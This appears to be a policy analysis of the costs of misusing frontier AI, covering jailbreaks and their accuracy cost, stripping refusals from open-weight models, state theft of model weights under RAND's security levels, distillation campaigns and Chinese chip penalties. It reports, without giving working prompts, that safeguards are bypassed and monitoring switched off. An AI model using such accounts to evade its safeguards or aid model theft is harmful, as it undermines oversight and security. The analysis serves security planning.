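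A ban hurts only if a new account is hard to get. OpenAI runs separate programmes that give vetted security researchers and life-science organisations more help than the public gets, and somebody who loses that kind of access cannot replace it with a new email address. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Most accounts are vetted far less strictly, as Anthropic's difficulty with nationality shows. Even strict checks would be a modest obstacle to an intelligence service, which can put forward real people with genuine documents.

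### What the attacker gets for the money

A jailbreak might also make a model's answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named this loss and measured it by testing models with and without a jailbreak on questions with known answers. Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 91 per cent, though at least one caused no loss. The loss was no smaller in larger models, which suggested that it might persist.

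The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, has not lasted on newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1 per cent of its normal accuracy on average. The strongest, Opus 4.6 with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7 per cent, and only 2 per cent under the most effective jailbreak in the study. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on the tax in their safety cases. AISI's jailbreaks also extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

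Jailbreaks may still reduce a model's performance on harder work. Performance fell more on questions that demanded more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 per cent. The main figures may also slightly understate the loss, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of putting the question for each jailbreak and reported the best, whereas an attacker without an answer key would not know which was best. But skilled attackers can find the jailbreaks that reduce performance least, so the remaining loss mainly affects those already hindered by the cost of finding a jailbreak.

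The attacker must then act on the answer. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, want safety tests to take this into account:

expected harm = severity × chance that the user carries it out

Chen and colleagues assume that a harmful plan is less likely to be carried out if it requires more money, expertise and equipment. They rate both severity and this execution cost on a five-point scale. They found that models refuse requests with high execution costs more firmly than those with low ones. The harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations had overwhelmingly low execution costs, averaging 1.35 and 1.13. They conclude that models are weakest where most real misuse occurs.

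This is a reasonable criticism of safeguards against everyday misuse, but it applies less well to catastrophes. How likely someone is to carry out a plan depends on who they are, and a plan that is too expensive for one person may be routine for a funded programme. On a five-point scale, a catastrophe also counts as only five times as bad as the mildest harm. If the real ratio is in the thousands or millions, a developer has good reason to refuse requests for expensive plans most firmly, even if hardly anyone who makes them could follow through.

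### Models that anyone can download

Defenders can impose repeated costs on attackers only while they control the model. When a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot ban them or fix weaknesses. AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, and that users can switch off any separate monitoring.

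Open models have also trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the security company F5 cites. The estimate is for general ability, and the gap may be wider or narrower for a particular dangerous skill. Where the gap is that short, an attacker who cannot jailbreak a closed model can wait a few months and download an open one of similar ability.

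Tamper resistance is meant to make safeguards more expensive to remove. Researchers usually measure it by how much retraining a safeguard survives. Ordinary refusal training fails after a few steps. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) achieved a much stronger result by filtering dangerous biological material out of the training data so that the model never learned it. On models with about 7 billion parameters, the protection withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material. But retraining on this scale costs only about $200. AISI describes the evidence for filtering as early and says it is unclear how well the method will work in practice.

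Even with perfect tamper resistance, nobody will pay more to restore a missing ability than it would cost to train an equivalent model from scratch, and that cost is falling. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed every eight months, a model that costs $10 million to train today will cost about $440,000 in three years and less than $20,000 in six. Cheaper chips would make the cost fall faster. The most an attacker would have to pay is probably lower still, because they need to teach the model only the missing subject.

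Tamper resistance can therefore delay people with small budgets. It is unlikely to matter to a group that can afford a laboratory and staff, because even $10,000 of computing would be a minor expense for them.

### Does a state need a jailbreak?

AISI is part of a government, so its results show what a small state team can do in a working day. Its work is easier because it has the developers' cooperation and no need to hide, but another government could hire people of similar skill. Nothing in the published figures suggests that the cost of a jailbreak would deter that government.

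Many states could do without a jailbreak. A state with its own specialists would gain little from a commercial model's help, and it can run an open-weight model privately. Jailbreaking the best closed model would help such a state only as far as that model is better than the best one it already has. Epoch AI puts the average gap between closed and open-weight models at about four months of progress.

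A state that uses a foreign company's model also takes on risks that it would avoid by using its own. The company can see the requests, cut off access in the middle of an operation and tell its own government. Anthropic has promised to give the US government its threat intelligence before publishing it. Some states accept these risks. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had bypassed Claude's safeguards and used the model for much of the work in an espionage campaign.

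Among states, those with money but too few experts have the most to gain from a jailbreak. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks includes mid-tier states, which the company considers short of the skills, staff and budget to attack power grids or international banking. Such a state could hire someone to find a jailbreak, or buy one, for far less than it would cost to train its own specialists. The developer can still slow the state down if it keeps closing the state's accounts, but it has to notice the misuse first.

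## What would a state pay to steal a model?

A capable state could justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and perhaps billions, to steal a leading developer's models or methods, though it may need to spend only a few million. Theft also gives a state much more than a jailbreak does, because no foreign company can monitor its requests or close its account. The leading developers do not claim they could prevent theft by the most capable states.

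### Five classes of attacker

RAND (2024) provides the standard estimates of the resources needed to steal a model, based on interviews with 32 experts and a review of the literature on real attacks. It sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each capacity has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to withstand attacks of that class.

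| Capacity | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Level meant to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security experience | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | SL3 |
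| OC4 | 100 specialists from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so one government can appear in several of them. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. OC3 includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have little money but already have access. RAND put them there because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate. The assurance is also weaker at higher security levels. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" attacks of its class, while an SL5 system is one that someone could plausibly claim would do so for most attacks.

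The headcounts date from 2024, and AI has since reduced the number of people an attack needs. Anthropic's (2026) threat report, covering December 2025 to August 2026, found that AI lets attackers work faster and with fewer resources. CyberScoop summarised the report as showing that state hackers have lost the skill advantage they once had over lone criminals. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) notes that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme. Breaking into a company is much less than copying its weights, but the team was also far smaller than the ten professionals in OC3. RAND defines each class by comparison with a human team, so a small group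 with a good model may now belong one or two rows further down the table than its size suggests.

### Scores that already include willingness

RAND's experts rated how feasible each of 38 kinds of attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND defines these scores as the chance that the target has the weakness, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and risk. An attack may therefore score low only because the experts expected the attacker to hold back, even if it had the ability to succeed.

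The list includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. Many governments have soldiers who could storm an office building, so a low score for that attack would mostly reflect the experts' belief that a government would not risk a war over it. The experts may well be right in peacetime. But such a score is not good evidence that a determined state would not attack, because it would rest mostly on that assumption.

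The same assumption affects the security levels. RAND generally adds a countermeasure to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. If the experts underestimated what a state would risk, the countermeasure could be missing from the level meant to stop that state, and a developer could meet that level and still be exposed to the attack.

The scores also apply to a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences, and each covers only one step of the theft. A state can try more than once. If each complete operation had a 5 per cent chance of success and attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeded would be 64 per cent. At $10 million each, the 20 operations would cost $200 million, a fifth of the maximum for a single OC5 operation. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed one may alert the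 defender or help the attacker improve the next.

RAND's scale stops at $1 billion, but that is not an estimate of the most a state would pay. If an attacker goes ahead whenever p × V > C, a state that valued a model at $20 billion and had a one-in-four chance of getting it could justify spending up to $5 billion. It is unclear whether the extra $4 billion would improve its chances, since it may run out of experts or time first. But a developer that reached SL5 could not cite RAND's scale as evidence that it could withstand a $5 billion operation.

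### The price of one more operation

RAND warns that a common way to estimate the strength of a defence, adding up what an attacker would have to buy, is misleading when the attacker is a state. In RAND's example, a tool that exploits a flaw in the Chrome browser to run code on someone else's computer might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. States routinely develop such tools and use them many times, so one more operation costs them much less than building the capability from nothing.

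States already invest heavily in cyber operations. American spy agencies carried out 231 of them in 2011, and in 2020 the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and another $2.6 billion for training. RAND also cites a remark by the director of the FBI implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year. Both figures are much weaker evidence than a published budget, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

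Suppose an intelligence service spends $1 billion a year on staff, tools and agents and runs 200 operations, at an average of $5 million each. If it has people free and already has suitable tools, one more operation might cost it only $500,000 for servers, travel and bribes. A defender who estimated the cost of building the same team and tools from scratch might arrive at $50 million, 100 times what the extra operation would cost the service.

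RAND partly allows for this by budgeting only for the operation itself and assuming that the state already has its infrastructure. An OC4 operation has at most $10 million for 100 people working for a year, or $100,000 per person. That would barely cover such specialists' salaries in a rich country, so their employer must already own most of what they use.

Using an existing tool still costs something, because each use may expose the flaw it exploits. If one use in ten exposes a flaw that cost $500,000, each use costs $50,000 on average in lost tools. The state also has to take specialists off other targets, and it risks sanctions or retaliation if the victim identifies it. A well-defended developer can force the state to use its rarest tools and best people, which it may prefer to save for something else.

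AI lowers the marginal cost further, because adding another target costs very little if a model does most of the hacking. According to Anthropic, the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 used it against about thirty companies and agencies and broke into a small number of them.

Past operations give only a rough idea of what states will spend. The best-known figure is for Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that it reportedly cost about $1 billion. He does not break the figure down, so it may include tools and agents that the attackers already had or later reused. Stuxnet was also sabotage, which has different requirements from theft. The figure is some evidence that states will spend on that scale for a high priority,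 though it is of little use for estimating what stealing a model would cost.

There seems to be no public figure for what hackers spent to steal design data on the American F-35 fighter. The public cases may also be unrepresentative, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### What the prize is worth

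The training cost that a thief avoids gives a first estimate of what the weights are worth. A $10 million operation to steal GPT-4, which cost $78 million to train, would have been worthwhile if its chance of success was above 13 per cent. For Gemini Ultra, which cost nearly $200 million, the threshold would have been about 5 per cent. A $1 billion operation to steal either model would not have been worthwhile on this basis, even if success were certain. But those were 2023 models, and Brundage expected training runs to cost more than Stuxnet soon, if they did not already.

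A thief saves more than the cost of the final training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, that sum excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A thief needs some hardware to run a stolen model, but much less than it takes to develop one.

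On the other hand, weights lose value quickly. If algorithms keep improving at their past rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. An OC5 operation takes years, so a state that set out to steal one particular model would end up with an old one. It would do better to establish lasting access to the developer and take whatever was newest. Most of the cost would then come from the first theft, and later ones would be cheap.

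A developer's market value is a worse guide to what a state would pay, because it reflects expected profits that depend on customers, staff and data centres a thief does not get. Nor could the thief openly sell the stolen model in countries where the developer can go to court. A $1 billion operation is therefore not necessarily worthwhile just because the developer is worth $1 trillion. Market value is more useful for judging how much the developer has to lose, and therefore how much it could reasonably spend on defence.

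Military and intelligence value has no market price. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they could. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that both companies have restricted access to their cryptographic research. A government that stole such discoveries might be able to read a rival's secrets for years. It could not buy that ability elsewhere, so a defender has no market price to check an estimate of its value against.

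Even a state that values a model highly has a limited budget. If North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, a $1 billion theft would exceed its annual budget. Spread over four years, the theft would take 31 to 63 per cent of each year's budget. A $10 million operation would take at most 2.5 per cent of one year's budget. Defences that force an attacker to mount an OC5 operation instead of an OC4 one could therefore stop North Korea, but the United States could afford either.

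### The attackers that developers leave out

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a tier of its safety policy, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described the security part of that tier as protecting the model's weights against non-state threats. The policy also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not those that devise new attacks for a particular victim.

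Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 kept this limit. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, and so are states that use novel chains of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic says no frontier model developer, itself included, can stop such attackers.

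Anthropic leaves these states out because it cannot reliably stop them. It does not argue that they would find the theft too expensive. It expects theft to become more attractive as stricter identity checks and defences against distillation close off other ways to get at its models' abilities. It also expects defence to become harder, because attackers are improving faster than defences and the company keeps adding computing sites, some with weaker security than others.

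Brundage writes that some other developers acknowledge they cannot yet stop sophisticated states but are working towards it, while others do not even aim to. He blames competition. No company is more than a few months ahead of its nearest rival, so none can accept security measures that would slow its research by half or drive its researchers to a competitor.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said they were "not even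 fully" at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since outsiders may miss controls they cannot see, though they may also miss weaknesses. It does little to undermine the main conclusion, because Anthropic concedes in its own risk report that it cannot stop the most capable states. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account.

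The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters mainly for crime syndicates and insiders. Neither rating would be enough against OC4, a team of 100 with up to $10 million. The leading states can field more than 100 such teams a year. If the reviews are right, a state might need far less than $1 billion to steal a model.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies have been recruiting from US intelligence agencies to improve their security, and that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. Stronger security could cost the companies a lot, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026).

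### Can anyone defend the weights?

Brundage thinks so, although he accepts that stopping a capable state is extremely hard. He argues that weights are very large and that almost nobody needs direct access to them, because users and most researchers need only the model's answers. A developer can therefore keep the weights inside a data centre and strictly limit what leaves it.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and a thief can smuggle out one gigabyte a day without setting off an alarm. Copying everything would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If algorithms keep improving on trend, training an equivalent model by then would cost about a three-hundredth of what it does today. Anthropic already lists limits on outgoing data among its ten main controls, as well as a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. It has redacted its caveats on six of the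 ten, so outsiders cannot tell how well those six work.

Brundage also wants companies to inspect the cables that enter and leave a data centre, allow only approved kinds of data through them, and hire well-funded teams to try to break in. He points out that the private keys that secure Internet traffic would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely protect them. Nuclear weapons are so well guarded that a government does better to build its own than to steal one. He hopes to make AI weights, too, much more expensive to steal than to recreate.

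Making theft more expensive than training would deter a state that can train a comparable model itself. It might not deter one that lacks the necessary chips or engineers. Such a state would compare the cost of the theft with the value of having the model, which could be far higher than the cost of training it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models. It divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proof to check that the design of the most critical components does what it should. RAND says that developers could build such facilities now with proven technology.

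The facilities would have limited connections to the outside world, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they will not suit most other uses. They would also protect a model only if no other copy were easier to steal. One of the attacks on RAND's 2024 list is to look for additional, less secure copies of the data, so a thief would target an ordinary research cluster instead of an SL5 facility if the developer kept the weights on both.

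### Ideas are harder to guard

A developer that protected its weights perfectly could still lose the methods it used to produce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems more capable or efficient. Some take up tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences. Experts at their workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which most modern language models rely, could leak through an overheard phone call, which limits on outgoing data would not prevent.

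Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal insights. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal too much in casual conversation or at conferences. They judged several methods feasible even for OC1, an amateur with $1,000, because these methods rely on the defender's mistakes. Examples include using exposed passwords and getting information from former employees.

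The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that no single person can give away all of it. At the lower levels, this can simply mean sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 4 adds shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report personal relationships. At level 5, researchers could not work remotely and might live on site, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

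Such rules would be especially damaging in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed that defending against capable states would require strong and very expensive protection, but disagreed about whether it was worth the cost. Those from intelligence generally considered the advanced physical measures essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or cost-effective. Brundage suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, so he concentrates on weights.

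Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, while stolen insights can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The thief needs chips, data and engineers to use the insights, so they are worth most to a state with a substantial AI industry of its own.

Such a state could save billions of dollars by stealing algorithmic insights. If algorithms keep improving at the trend rate, a developer two years behind would pay about $8 billion for a training run that costs the leader $1 billion. Stealing all the missing insights would save $7 billion on that run alone, seven times the largest budget on RAND's scale. This is an upper limit, because the leader's rivals publish some of the same ideas or discover them independently, sometimes within weeks.

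## Does inefficient replication keep capabilities contained?

A rival that cannot steal a model can still build its own less efficiently, with slower chips or older methods. The extra cost has delayed China's AI companies, but the best open models, most of them Chinese, trail the closed American ones by only a few months. Replication can also mean an AI system copying itself onto more computers. Inefficiency could matter more in that case, because a system with no backer has to earn the money it spends.

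### How penalties multiply

A chip industry under sanctions can be worse in several ways at once. Suppose its chips do a third of the work of the best foreign ones. Its factories get 40 working chips from every 100 they start, against 80 abroad (the yield), and its data centres put 30 per cent of the chips' capacity to use, against 40 per cent (the utilisation). The penalties multiply:

3 × 2 × 1.33 = 8

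The industry has to start eight chips for every one that its foreign rival starts, though none of its weaknesses is worse than threefold.

Electricity needs a separate calculation because factories throw faulty chips away, so a low yield adds nothing to a data centre's power bill. If the domestic chips need 2.5 times as much power for the same work at full speed, and draw nearly as much while they wait for data, they use about 3.3 times as much electricity overall (2.5 × 1.33). Chips and electricity are separate bills, so the multiplier of 8 applies only to chips and the 3.3 only to electricity. If $100 of computing by the best route consists of $60 for chips, $10 for electricity and $30 for everything else, the worse route costs $480 + $33 + $30 = $543, or 5.4 times as much. Halving the price of electricity would save only about $17.

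### A Huawei cluster and an Nvidia one

The best-documented real case is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the Chinese company's Ascend 910C chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips. Each Ascend has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei uses five times as many. The table adds Nvidia's own rating for its system and the prices the Financial Times reported in 2025. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

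| | Nvidia NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei's penalty for equal computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops | – |
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 3.2 |
| Electricity (Nvidia = 1) | 1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Price | about $3 million | about $8.2 million | 1.6 |

The penalty in money is only half the penalty in chips. One likely reason is that Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make, while Huawei may accept a smaller profit to win customers. The price therefore understates how much of China's factory capacity the worse route uses.

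Electricity adds little to the cost of the Huawei system. If the Nvidia system draws about 140 kilowatts, the Huawei one draws about 570. At 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, running the Huawei system costs $280,000 a year in electricity, or 3 per cent of its purchase price. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips but has plenty of power, having added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid contains. In that position, it makes sense to choose a design that uses extra electricity to make up for weak chips.

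The CloudMatrix is weaker evidence about what China could build with only its own components, because Huawei evaded the controls to build it. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, made most of the processors, and that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of them through another company. The memory came from a stockpile of Samsung parts. A cluster built only from Chinese components would presumably have carried a larger penalty.

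According to TrendForce, a market research firm, Huawei's chairman said that a later system, the Atlas 950, would use 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's NVL144 and deliver 6.7 times the computing power. That is about 8.5 times as many chips for the same computing power, compared with 3.2 times for the CloudMatrix. The two comparisons use different number formats, so the increase is only approximate. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* gives the totals as 8 exaflops from 8,192 Huawei chips and 1.2 exaflops from the Nvidia system (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops).

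Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply this gap by the gap in performance per chip and estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. A customer with unlimited money could outbid others for Huawei's chips, but could still buy no more than Huawei had made.

### What China has paid for its own chips

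China's government has accepted these penalties for more than a decade. Its national chip investment fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, about $95 billion in all at recent exchange rates. Much of this money buys shares in companies and may earn a return, so not all of it counts as a subsidy. Provincial and city governments have added more.

Some of the money has in effect paid for wasteful production while Chinese chipmakers learned to reduce the waste. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and China cannot buy them. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, instead uses an older kind of machine and prints the finest layers in several passes, each of which takes time and adds a chance of error. In early 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per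 cent more than TSMC for comparable chips and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later the newspaper put the yield on Huawei's AI chips at close to 40 per cent, double the previous year's figure, and reported that their production had become profitable for the first time.

Local governments also pay part of the running costs. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Technology companies had complained that, for the same output, these chips needed 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with US rules. Electricity is a small part of the total cost, but the discount still matters to a company choosing between two chips.

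The most ambitious project is China's attempt to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate the ultraviolet light, but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Recruiters had offered signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000 to specialists from abroad. Such sums can attract scarce experts, but the project still needed years of trial and error.

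### Cutting off rented chips

Chinese companies could avoid much of the penalty by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. US export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but still let Chinese firms use the same chips over the Internet. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap, with the stated aim of preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

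The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres that work together over a network count as one. Those already providing such services have 90 days to get a licence. Officials suspect that chips also reach China through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to these countries, with an exception for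 qualifying US-owned customers.

Early reports suggest that losing rented chips would slow Chinese AI developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, who say the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing entirely. Z.AI, another developer, had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but a source told the newspaper that the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later.

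These companies and their backers are willing to pay, so the reports are good evidence that a penalty can slow even a determined rival. But the slowdown is modest. Doubling the interval between releases from six months to a year raises the average age of a company's newest model from about three months to six, though each model may also be weaker than it would have been. The forecast also assumes a complete cut-off, whereas the rule allows licences and small rentals.

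The longer-term effect depends on how quickly China's chip factories expand. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms. If the US government strictly enforced limits on remote access, smuggling and chip exports, the gap in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. By 2030 it could widen to 17-fold if Chinese production grew slowly, or shrink to fivefold if it grew fast. Under a looser policy that let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold with slow growth or threefold with fast growth. The scenarios rest on many assumptions, and Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy somewhere between the two. But strict controls with fast Chinese growth would leave about the same gap in 2030 as loose controls with slow growth, so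 strict controls may mainly delay Chinese firms by a few years.

### When the substitute is cheaper

All these arguments assume that the substitute route costs more than the original one. Distillation can cost less (an efficiency penalty below one), because a developer that trains its model on another model's answers avoids some of the research, data collection and failed experiments that went into the first model.

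On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory naming the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say distillation significantly shortened the companies' development times and lowered their training costs, and call it the core of the companies' strategy. In one recent example, Moonshot used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

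At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, buying 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $250,000, which is very little compared with the cost of developing a leading model. The agencies say the companies paid less than the normal rate by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. The companies also used unofficial resellers, known as transfer stations, to hide where requests came from and get round the American companies' ban on users in China.

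The advisory doesn't estimate the savings, and some of its details are doubtful. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Several of them, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek could have used some of these later models to train the updated versions of R1 and V3 it released during 2025, but the list cannot explain how it made the original R1. The agencies' claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is misleading is better supported, since the figure covers only the final training run.

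China rejected the accusations. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry instead called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The commerce ministry's argument is about whether distillation is legitimate, and is compatible with distillation saving money.

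A distiller needs continued access to someone else's model, which gives the defender a chance to raise the distiller's costs. The agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts and share what they find. They also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This makes each answer worth less without changing its price, so it reduces V in the attacker's calculation instead of raising C.

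Such defences seem to be having some effect. A source told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's flagship model, GLM-5.5. Z.AI meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with 750 billion parameters (learned numbers), and said that a new design let it match models three or four times the size. If so, the company has found another way to reduce its need for computing power as distillation becomes harder.

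### How much computing does a leading model need?

To judge whether a rival can afford to replicate a model, outsiders need to know how much computing the original took to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

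IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish thinks a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some powerful models, and that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, so a rival might need more computing power for the same result.

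Huawei's hardware could perform a run of 10²⁶ operations. One CloudMatrix at 30 per cent utilisation performs 9 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, so it would take about 35 years. A hundred of them would take just over four months, and would contain 38,400 chips and cost about $820 million. Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC's processors were enough for 1.05 million Ascend 910Cs in 2024 and 2025, and this cluster would use less than 4 per cent of them. A 25-fold gap in total output therefore still leaves enough for a single run of this size.

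Older methods would raise the cost further. A developer two years behind in algorithms might need about eight times the computing power. To finish in the same time, it would then need 800 systems, which would cost $6.6 billion and use 29 per cent of those chips. That is a serious commitment even for a large company. A government could still choose to make it, but the chips could not serve customers or run other experiments in the meantime.

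Most computing power goes to those other uses. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The hypothetical $820 million cluster would cost about 8 per cent of that quarter's spending. A rival could therefore afford to match one model and still lack the computing power to try out ideas for the next one or to serve millions of users. That is a severe handicap for a commercial competitor, but a state that wants one dangerous capability may need only one model.

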